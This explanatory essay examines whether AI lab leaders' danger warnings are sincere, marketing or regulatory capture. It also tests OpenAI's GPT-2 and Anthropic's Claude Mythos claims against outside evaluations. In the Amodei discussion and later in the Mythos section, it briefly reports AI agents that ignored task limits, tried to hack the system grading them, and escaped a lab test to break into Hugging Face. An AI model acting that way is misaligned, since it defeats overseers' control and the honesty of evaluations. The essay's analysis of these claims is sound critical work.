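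AI Impacts also reports medians of at least 5% among researchers in both industry and academia. This supports a weaker version of Alexander's argument, that people can take extinction seriously without being paid by a lab. "Just as concerned" goes too far, because Amodei's 10% to 25% is at least twice the typical researcher's figure on two of the three questions. The respondents also weren't specialists in AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had limited exposure to basic AI safety concepts.

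Alexander's individual examples are less convincing than the survey, because anyone can pick examples that suit their argument. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio now warn of catastrophe, and Alexander says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, although Hinton worked at Google until quitting in 2023. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried. If owning such a company were enough to make people warn of catastrophe, LeCun should be warning of it too.

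The evidence for the second argument is good in Amodei's case. Alexander points to a 62-page discussion from October 2013 in which Amodei debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, when Amodei had no job in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei told an interviewer that he hoped to get AI organisations to cooperate on safety. That year he also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that the labs might form a coalition. So Amodei didn't invent his fear or his interest in coordination to sell shares in 2026.

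However, Amodei's old fear can't explain everything he said in September. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. By the time he changed his mind, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, and the leading company has more reason than the others to suggest that everyone slow down. Amodei attributes the change to faster progress and the Hugging Face attack, which is also plausible, and we can't use a debate from 2013 to choose between the two explanations.

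The charge that the plots would be foolish has some merit. Airlines don't promote themselves by warning that their planes may crash, and the September warnings drew the president's ridicule and renewed calls for a halt. But companies do foolish things, and some of these plots are less foolish than others. A firm that could meet a strict safety rule more cheaply than its competitors might sensibly accept some ridicule to get the rule passed.

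A sincere warning can still help sell a product. Serazio writes that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", because investors who have paid for the most powerful technology in history will hear that they got it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he says but objects that his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

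Funding might also have favored worried founders. Someone who thinks AI could end the world usually thinks it could also be worth trillions, which gives them a strong reason to start a company. Investors who share that view of AI's power have a strong reason to fund it. After ten years of this, sincerely frightened people could be running the biggest labs, partly because investors chose to fund them. This selection would make company leaders' warnings weaker evidence, but not worthless. It would explain less of the worry among academics, though they too chose to work on AI, perhaps because they expected it to be powerful. LeCun's $3 billion company is one sign that investors will also back a founder who isn't afraid.

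Arguments that lab leaders are sincere refute the crudest charge, that they made the danger up. Whether their warnings work as marketing depends on how investors, the public and legislators respond.

### Whether danger sells

People who call a warning advertising usually point to its timing. Amodei published an earlier warning, "The Adolescence of Technology", on January 26, 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). Seventeen days later, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* says the timing was "not coincidental" and calls the essay a pitch deck.

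How surprising is a gap of 17 days? Suppose a lab has four funding events a year, counting new rounds, employee share sales and large loans, and a critic calls a warning suspicious if it comes within 30 days before one of them. If the windows don't overlap, they cover this share of the year:

4 × 30 / 365 ≈ 0.33

So about a third of warnings would look suspicious even if the lab picked their dates at random. If it issued six in a year, the chance that at least one would fall in a window is:

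1 − (1 − 0.33)^6 ≈ 0.91

A critic who searches the calendar for a match will find at least one by chance about nine times in ten. Shortening the window to 17 days, just long enough to include the January essay, still leaves a 71% chance of at least one match among six. With the longer window, four or more matches out of six would happen by chance about one time in ten. Five or more would happen less than 2% of the time, so a critic who found that many would have a case worth answering.

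The choice of window also matters. Amodei's September essay appeared 44 days before Anthropic published its S-1 and 68 days before its shares began trading, so it doesn't count as suspicious under the 30-day rule. A critic could widen the window to 90 days to include it, but four such windows cover almost the whole year, so practically every warning would count. A fair test would fix the window, the list of warnings and the list of funding events before anyone compared the dates. It would also include the lab's optimistic essays, to see whether they cluster around funding events too.

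Even a real cluster could have an innocent cause. A lab that has just built a much stronger model has more to warn about and more to show investors, so the model could explain both the essay and the funding round. Investors also tend to negotiate a round of this size for weeks or months, and many may have decided before January 26. The Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation explain the September timing at least as well as a share sale more than two months away.

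The New Republic cites no study of how investors or customers react to danger claims, though its argument depends on that reaction. A researcher could show investors two descriptions of the same company, identical except for a warning, and ask what they would pay. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November, so a researcher could also compare their price with those of similar companies on the days when Amodei publishes a warning. It would take many warnings to separate their effect from that of other news, and they might raise the price or lower it.

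Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes including efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. His examples show AI organising book clubs and helping with fan letters and eulogies. So when companies pay for airtime to reach consumers, they seem to want AI to look useful and familiar. Investors might want to hear something different.

The September essay doesn't work very well as an advertisement for AI's power, either. Amodei dwells on agents that ignored the limits of their task and tried to hack the system grading them, which would put off a business considering giving agents access to its accounts. To sell Claude, he could have blamed OpenAI for the attack, but he wrote that less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

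The warning is more plausibly an advertisement for the company's carefulness. ABC News reports that the labs saw Coxon's post as a chance to present themselves as cautious leaders when they needed fresh capital, and Quartz had already read the January essay as partly a "positioning statement". Amodei comes close to confirming that caution attracts people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then "almost without fail" take more interest in that practice. He adds that customers sometimes have a similar effect, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. By his own description, this is marketing, which benefits the public if the practice is real and rivals copy it, but misleads people if the practice is only for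 show.

Critics who call the warnings criti-hype also have to show that the labs' claims were inflated. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. AI researchers, skilled forecasters and the public had mostly expected too little. Company leaders had expected slightly too much, and what they predicted for the next six months typically took between six and 18. Todd scored predictions of AI's capabilities, and nobody can yet score a prediction of extinction in the same way. But his results make it harder to dismiss the leaders' claims about AI's power as empty advertising. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), published by the British campaign group Pull the Plug, calls the September forecasts criti-hype but also says that the existential threat is "very real".

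### Whether it distracts from present harms

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks the September warnings made life easier for the labs. She told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that people were again discussing existential risk while giving lower priority to present dangers, and pointed out that militaries already use AI systems to kill people. Mass surveillance and the environmental effects of data centres are also uncomfortable subjects for the labs. *AI and the falling sky*, a medical ethics paper, also argues that extinction makes headlines at the expense of immediate threats, and that technology leaders have a conflict of interest when they lead public debate about AI ethics.

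*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. Participants in the first and third were American, and those in the second were split equally between Britain and the United States. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter, though not every experiment asked all three.

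Reading about AI catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. It didn't reliably reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, readers of the catastrophe headlines also rated AI's capability to cause immediate harms 0.18 points higher. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

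In the second experiment, one result pointed the other way. The catastrophe headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so some effects would look real by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). They tried again with 4,800 new participants and found a change of 0.11 in the opposite direction, well within the range of chance. This larger study is a good reason to discount the earlier result.

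These experiments count heavily against the idea that a frightening headline makes readers forget about bias or job losses. Shoker's complaint, though, is about which subjects companies and governments take up, and the experiments don't refute it. Readers' responses to five headlines can't show whether a Senate committee drops a hearing on surveillance, or whether a newspaper moves its one AI reporter from data centres to extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts the findings about individuals but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Shoker, who has seen a lab's policy work from the inside, offers an observation rather than a measurement. Somebody could measure the effect by counting hearings, news stories and grants on each subject before and after September 2026, allowing for the possibility that interest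 in all of them rose together.

The labs' statements about present harms are easier to check. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concedes that a warning could distract if it was very abstract, dealt only with systems that don't exist yet, and explicitly played down current harms. Amodei's September essay mostly doesn't fit that description. It builds on an attack that had already happened and lists cyberattacks and economic disruption among the risks. He is less forthcoming about the environment. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he described public hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for broader economic anxieties, although he thinks AI companies should cover any rise in electricity prices. People who object to a data centre's noise or water use may feel that this doesn't address their complaint.

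Experts without a lab's interests disagree about which AI risks matter most, so there is no single agenda from which labs could be distracting everybody. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick, from 24 areas of risk, the three that concerned them most over the five years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. A lab that talked only about weapons would be raising a danger many experts worry about but leaving out another, concentration of power, that involves the lab itself.

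### Who would pay for the rules

The capture argument is the most serious of the three, because companies in many industries have used safety rules against their competitors. Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, makes it against Amodei in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He compares Anthropic to a brand-name drug maker that gets to design the approval process for generics and makes it so expensive that none reach the market. Miller writes that only rich companies could afford the tests Amodei wants, and that a ten-person start-up couldn't cope with the paperwork.

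Amodei proposed in his June essay that any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power should have to pass outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Labs would also have to protect their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

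The computing threshold weakens Miller's example. A start-up with ten employees usually builds on somebody else's model, and training one above the threshold would probably cost far more than testing it. The proposal would be a greater threat to other developers. Suppose the tests for one model cost $10 million. Anthropic earns that in less than an hour and a half, while a developer with revenue of $100 million a year would need more than a month. Developers who let anyone download their models also can't take a model back if the government later finds it dangerous. That problem would indirectly hurt start-ups that depend on free models. If the threshold stayed the same while computing became cheaper, it would also apply to smaller companies every year. So the proposal would probably favour Anthropic over some rivals, even if it's a good one.

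A lab's record on bills is better evidence than its essays. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, undergo outside audits and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI opposed it and Musk supported it. Amodei, who describes his feelings about the bill as mixed, asked for changes in July 2024. After legislators made many of them, he wrote in August that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 Anthropic supported SB 53. It also backed similar transparency laws in New York and Illinois.

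| Proposal | Main requirements | Anthropic's position | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | Safety plans, outside audits, ability to shut models down | Mixed; asked for changes | Developers of the most expensive models, including Anthropic |
| SB 53, 2025 (law) | Published safety plans, incident reports | Supported | Developers with revenue above $500 million, including Anthropic |
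| Testing plan, June 2026 | Outside tests, government power to block a release | Proposed it | Smaller developers above the threshold; developers of downloadable models |
| Principles for a law, November 2026 | Risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on speed | Proposed them | The labs using AI most heavily to build AI, including Anthropic |

All four proposals would bind Anthropic, and the heaviest duties in SB 53 don't apply to small companies, so this record doesn't fit the crude version of the capture story, in which a lab demands rules that hurt only others. Karpf argues for a subtler version, in which Anthropic wants the government to require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such a rule would cost Anthropic almost nothing extra, while its competitors would have to catch up.

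Amodei was unenthusiastic about compulsory audits in 2024 and asked for them in 2026. The change doesn't favour either side, because both can explain it equally well. He says the dangers were too unclear in 2024 for anyone to write good rules. In his experience with Anthropic's own safety policy, requirements that mattered very little could take up 95% of the compliance effort. Karpf could reply that by 2026 Anthropic had its testing in place and had overtaken its rivals, so compulsory audits had become an advantage for the company.

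Amodei's plan to slow the whole industry down is similarly ambiguous. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A lab might need that assurance before agreeing to slow down, but pacing would also tend to keep the leading companies, including Anthropic, in the lead. However, a limit on using AI to build better AI would most constrain whichever lab was doing it fastest, and METR's November estimate suggests that Anthropic's own progress had sped up.

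Readers can learn more from how Anthropic treats rules that it doesn't already follow. For example, Karpf mentions Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. Liability would cost Anthropic money whenever Claude did damage, no matter how many tests the company had run. Lobbying for a strong liability law would be good evidence against the capture story, while supporting only the tests Anthropic already runs would make Karpf's suspicion much more plausible.

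## Check the claim itself: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

A lab's lobbying record may show why it warns people, but not whether a particular model is dangerous. To find that out, readers have to set the motive aside and test the statement as if someone with nothing to gain had made it. They can ask five questions:

1. What exactly did the company claim?
2. Compared with what?
3. Did it count failures and false alarms?
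4. Who else checked?
5. What happened afterwards?

In two famous cases, a company announced a model but withheld it from general release as too risky. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic did it with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Amodei was OpenAI's research director at the time of the first announcement and Anthropic's chief executive by the second. Sceptics often cite GPT-2 as a reason to dismiss Mythos.

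### GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote a continuation when given the start of a text. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, the company said it would not release the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, produce abusive or fake social media posts, and automate spam. Many news reports shortened this to "too dangerous to release", but OpenAI had called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

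OpenAI compared GPT-2 with earlier language models and found that it beat the best previous results on seven of eight standard tests. That was good evidence of its ability but little help in judging its danger. A comparison with a person paid to write fake news would have been useful for that, but OpenAI didn't have one in February. OpenAI was fairly open about GPT-2's failures. It said that its best-known sample, a news story about unicorns in the Andes, had taken ten tries, and that GPT-2 wrote reasonable text about half the time even on subjects common in its training data.

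The company then released the model in stages, so that it and others could watch for misuse before each step. It published a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model on November 5. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the output was. The May version scored 6.07 out of 10, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so the last step made the output only slightly more credible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for their own causes. By November the restriction no longer achieved much, because two computer science graduates from Brown University had published their own copy of the full model in August, which they said took about $50,000 worth of computing.

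When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That is weak evidence of safety, because well-written machine spam is hard to recognise, and OpenAI admitted it couldn't be aware of every threat. Nobody knows what would have happened if it had released everything in February. Since 2024, OpenAI has repeatedly reported the kind of misuse it had feared, in covert influence campaigns that used its much stronger later models.

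OpenAI has since distanced itself from the decision, describing it in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) as "outsized caution" that made sense when the company expected AGI to arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later left the company, objected that OpenAI was rewriting history. He saw the staged release as an early example of the gradual approach that OpenAI now recommends. A precaution can be reasonable even if the danger never appears, so the lack of apparent harm after the release doesn't settle the disagreement.

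### What Anthropic claimed

The Mythos announcement of April 7, 2026 was much more specific. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI could now outdo all but the most skilled people at both finding software vulnerabilities and exploiting them. People often confuse these two skills. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working program that uses it.

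Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared how well Mythos and an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, could exploit a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working exploits.

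Anthropic also forecast that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who wouldn't use them safely, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". It gave no date or measure of severity, so the forecast is the hardest part of the announcement to test.

Anthropic gave Mythos to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers got similar models. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens. On June 2, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*,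 2026).

Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else, along with the details of more than 99% of the flaws, because developers hadn't fixed them yet. That is standard practice and protects users, but it meant readers had to take most of the claim on trust. Carlini and colleagues admitted this and published cryptographic hashes for some of the unrevealed findings. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Anyone who later receives the document can recompute the code to confirm that the text hasn't changed. A hash can therefore prove that Anthropic had written a particular report by April 7, but not that the flaw it describes was real or serious. The April hashes also covered only the few findings that the post discussed.

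### The critics

Altman called the announcement "fear-based marketing". Sacks accused Anthropic of a history of scare tactics, but thought people had to take this threat seriously. Emily Bender, a linguist and co-author of *The AI Con*, has long argued that talk of AI doom and talk of AI miracles both exaggerate what the systems can do. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects that describing AI as almost supernaturally dangerous makes people feel powerless, as if only the companies could help them. None of these objections addresses the numbers in the announcement.

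Altman was also criticising a competitor. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that his own company, OpenAI, has adopted a similar practice, giving unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking skills only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners. OpenAI could be copying successful marketing, but it evidently treats the risk as real.

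Khlaaf objected that Anthropic hadn't said how many of the model's reports were false alarms, or how it compared with existing security tools. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, saw steady progress rather than a leap, because Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known security benchmark and Opus 4.6 had already scored 66.6%.

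Anthropic replied mostly in two posts on May 22. One gave figures on false alarms. In the other, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained that the model's skill at building exploits was one of the main reasons for the restricted release. That usefully narrows the claim, because critics can't answer it just by showing that other models can find the same flaws.

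### Whether Mythos was better at building exploits

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests of Mythos. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. It failed to finish a second simulation, of an industrial system. AISI warned that the simulated networks had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could break into a well-defended company.

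OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed soon afterwards, and some people concluded that it was just as good as Mythos. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) compared it with a newer version of Mythos. The new Mythos succeeded at the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. This gap is weak evidence that the new Mythos is better, because ten attempts are very few. If two equally good models had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. The new Mythos also finished the industrial simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

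Other tests supply better evidence. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to build exploits. Mythos scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. Epoch AI also found two reasons for the confusion. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5, and both models scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks, which hides any difference between them.

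The second reason weakens Newport's argument. He took his scores from CyberGym, a benchmark that Epoch AI considers essentially saturated. The rise from 66.6% to 83.1% also roughly halves the failure rate, a bigger improvement than 16 percentage points sounds. Newport also repeats a researcher's objection that the Firefox exploits worked only with some common security features switched off, and that Opus had found the underlying flaws. Both points make the 181 exploits weaker evidence about attacks on ordinary users. But Anthropic ran the same experiment with both models, so neither point explains why one succeeded so much more often.

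### Whether Mythos was better at finding flaws

The best-known challenge came from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports taking flaws from Anthropic's announcement, cutting out the relevant code, and giving it to eight small, cheap models. All eight found a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model worked it out fully and another partly, while a third classified the code as robust.

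These models had a much easier task than Mythos, which had searched whole projects to find the flaws. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that AISLE gave them detailed context and hints. Fort acknowledges the tests don't show that small models could find and exploit the flaw unaided. He argues that a good system around the model can narrow the search. That may be true, but his company sells such systems.

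After a reader found that one of the small models also flagged the repaired FreeBSD code, AISLE ran another test. Six models each checked the flawed code three times and the repaired code three times. They caught the flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. An alarm from this group therefore multiplies the odds of a real flaw by only 1.5, the same as the interested speaker's warning in the earlier worked example. In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, models with these rates would raise 10 true alarms and 6,660 false ones. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, since repaired code may look more suspicious than ordinary code, but a developer would still have to sort through many of them.

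AISLE deserves credit for publishing a result that weakened its own headline. Many people had already repeated the headline, and Newport counted it twice. He quotes the chief executive of Hugging Face as reporting a separate test, but the words match Fort's, and a reader's comment under Newport's article says the executive was quoting AISLE. There was at least one other replication attempt, which The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* covers alongside AISLE's, noting that both leave Mythos a possible edge in building exploits.

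Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. Anthropic's programme offered him access to Mythos but he never received it, so someone else ran the model on about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent him the report. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, says the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team spent hours checking them and found that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. He concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than earlier tools.

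He also said that this was just one project. It was an unusually hard one, because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. A tool that finds little in code that others have just helped fix may still be better than they are. A fair comparison would require running the tools on the same untouched code with the same budget.

Stenberg's experience supports a broader warning about AI and security, even though he rejects Anthropic's version of it. In May his team was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and his wife had begun to worry about his working hours. The reports were better than ever, and researchers were using AI extensively to produce them.

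Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had a very different result. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. These are favorable results from Anthropic's partners, published by Anthropic about its own model. Epoch AI says the partners were also spending far more on the search, partly with free credits, so some of the increase might have come from more effort rather than a better model.

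Epoch AI judged Mythos very capable at finding flaws but couldn't tell how much better it was than earlier models on the same budget. The clearest improvements were fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws mattered. In Anthropic's own technical post, Carlini and colleagues had conceded part of the sceptics' case, writing that Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked.

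### How many of the flaws were real

Khlaaf's question about false alarms got a partial answer in May. Mythos had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms that Anthropic had engaged, checked 1,752 of the flaws with those ratings. They judged 90.6% to be real, so roughly one in ten was a false alarm, and they confirmed 62.4% as high or critical.

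Those figures are less flattering than the ones Anthropic reported in April, when human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The samples differ, and maintainers may play down flaws in their own projects. Still, Anthropic's April figure was a poor guide to how the maintainers would rate the flaws.

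The claim of "thousands" is probably true. Even if only half of the 6,202 were rated correctly, that would leave about 3,100 in open-source software alone. Partners reported more than 10,000 others, which outsiders can't check.

By November 2 the count had grown considerably. Anthropic's *coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) gives these totals for Mythos and other Claude models together:

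| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The share judged real was 94.2%, but this includes flaws that someone had already reported and ones that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. Anthropic calls the number of fixes a more reliable measure, though a slow one. Only 12% of the reported flaws had a fix. Several maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

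Garrity, whose company VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, audited the public ledger about five months into the programme. He found 245 withdrawn entries and only 202 fixed ones, which made him doubt the 91.4% accuracy that Anthropic claimed at the time. But the withdrawals made up 9% of the ledger's 2,736 entries. Even if they were all false alarms, that is about what 91.4% accuracy would produce, although more withdrawals could follow. He also couldn't reconcile the ledger's 202 fixes with the 421 that Anthropic's dashboard reported at the same time, and that complaint is harder to answer.

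### What happened afterwards

Anthropic said in April that wider access would depend on better safeguards. On June 9, nine weeks later, it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with strong restrictions on hacking. It gave selected partners a less restricted version, Mythos 5. The US government imposed export controls on both models on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access to both for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on June 30 and that access returned the next day. Since October 6, security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of less restricted access to Anthropic's models.

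Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 publicly recorded flaws of high or critical severity from notable organisations in June, more than three times the highest monthly figure before the Mythos announcement. Most of those records reflect defenders finding and reporting flaws, which was the programme's purpose. Other companies' models also contributed.

Attacks didn't increase nearly as fast. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) found evidence that attackers had used roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in the same period of 2025 and 196 in that of 2024. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. Only one of the 14 came from Anthropic's programme. The security company Recorded Future (2026) found that in most of the AI-assisted attacks it observed in the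 first half of 2026, AI added to familiar methods and did not replace them with fully autonomous operations.

Garrity concludes that the danger had been overhyped relative to the evidence so far. But his 1.3% is a weak test of Anthropic's warning, because it covers flaws that researchers found and reported, whereas Anthropic feared that attackers would find flaws first and keep them secret. A better measure is the share of attacked flaws that attackers were already using by the day of publication. That share fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026, which is mildly reassuring. But the typical delay between publication and evidence of an attack also fell, from 120 days to 80.

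The dates matter even more, because Garrity's figures stop at the end of June, when the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about three days. GPT-5.5 had been available for longer without a catastrophe, but it was weaker at building exploits. Anthropic considered Mythos dangerous if anyone could use it with few restrictions, and never released it that way. A quiet summer might mean that the danger was small, that the safeguards worked, or that the partners fixed the most important flaws in time. OpenAI's models did break into Hugging Face in July, but they had escaped from a test inside a lab, whereas Project Glasswing was meant to prevent misuse by outsiders.

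### The two cases compared

| Question | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly did the company claim? | Partly clear: it named kinds of misuse but gave no scale or date | Mostly clear: it gave numbers for flaws and exploits, but the forecast of severe harm was vague |
| Compared with what? | Weak: earlier models on language tests, with no comparison for misuse | Strong for building exploits, weak for finding flaws |
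| Did it count failures and false alarms? | Fairly well: it admitted that about half of the texts were poor | Poorly in April, better from May, with some totals that don't agree |
| Who else checked? | Well, by November 2019: two university teams studied it and two graduates copied it | Well for exploits, through AISI and outside benchmarks; partly for flaws, because most details remain secret |
| What happened afterwards? | No strong evidence of misuse during the staged release | Thousands of real flaws, few fixes, and no surge in early attacks by the end of June |

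OpenAI was right that GPT-2 wrote better than earlier models and that people could use it for propaganda, but there was no visible sign of the harm it feared from this model. Nobody can know whether releasing the full model immediately would have done more harm, but the copy from August 2019 suggests that the last few months of caution made little difference.

The claim about Mythos's ability to build exploits held up best. Mythos probably did find thousands of serious flaws, as claimed, although it rated many of them too severely. The belief that only Mythos could find such flaws was wrong, but it came more from press coverage than from Anthropic's technical post. It remains unknown whether an unrestricted release would have caused severe harm, and the question can't be settled with evidence from a restricted release.

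Both companies stood to gain attention and a reputation for powerful technology, so that incentive can't explain why the evidence for one warning was so much stronger than for the other. Commercial incentives were somewhat more useful for predicting the direction of errors. Anthropic's severity ratings were too high, which made Mythos look more impressive. AISLE at first didn't check whether the small models would also flag the repaired FreeBSD code. This made the models look more reliable than they were, which helped AISLE because it sells the system around the model. Neither error proves bad faith. Claude produced the severity ratings, and Garrity suspects it had only generic instructions. But a reader who can check only one number in a company's announcement should choose the one that would help the company most if it were too high.

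## Check danger figures from companies that sell protection

An overestimate of the danger is usually the error that would most help a safety vendor, because the vendor also sells the remedy. A roofer who offers free inspections is in a similar position. The roofer may be honest, and has certainly seen more roofs than the householder, but rarely loses money by finding loose tiles.

Vendors can also have reasons to understate danger. A vendor gains if the danger looks large in general but small for its customers, and a vendor that sells to AI companies has reason not to embarrass them. But vendors see attacks that nobody else sees, so ignoring all their figures would discard much of the available evidence. Readers can instead check six things.

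| Check | What to ask | How a figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What counts as one incident? | The vendor counts attempts that a filter stopped |
| Sample | Who or what did the vendor examine? | It surveyed its own customers, many of whom bought protection after an attack |
| Denominator | A share of what? | It reports how many systems failed at least once, but not how many attempts that took |
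| Comparison | Higher than what? | It blames AI for all the growth since 2022 |
| Data | Can an outsider repeat the count? | It publishes a chart without the records behind it |
| Money | Who paid for the study, and what do they sell? | The sponsor sells the recommended remedy |

### How one answer adds $10 billion

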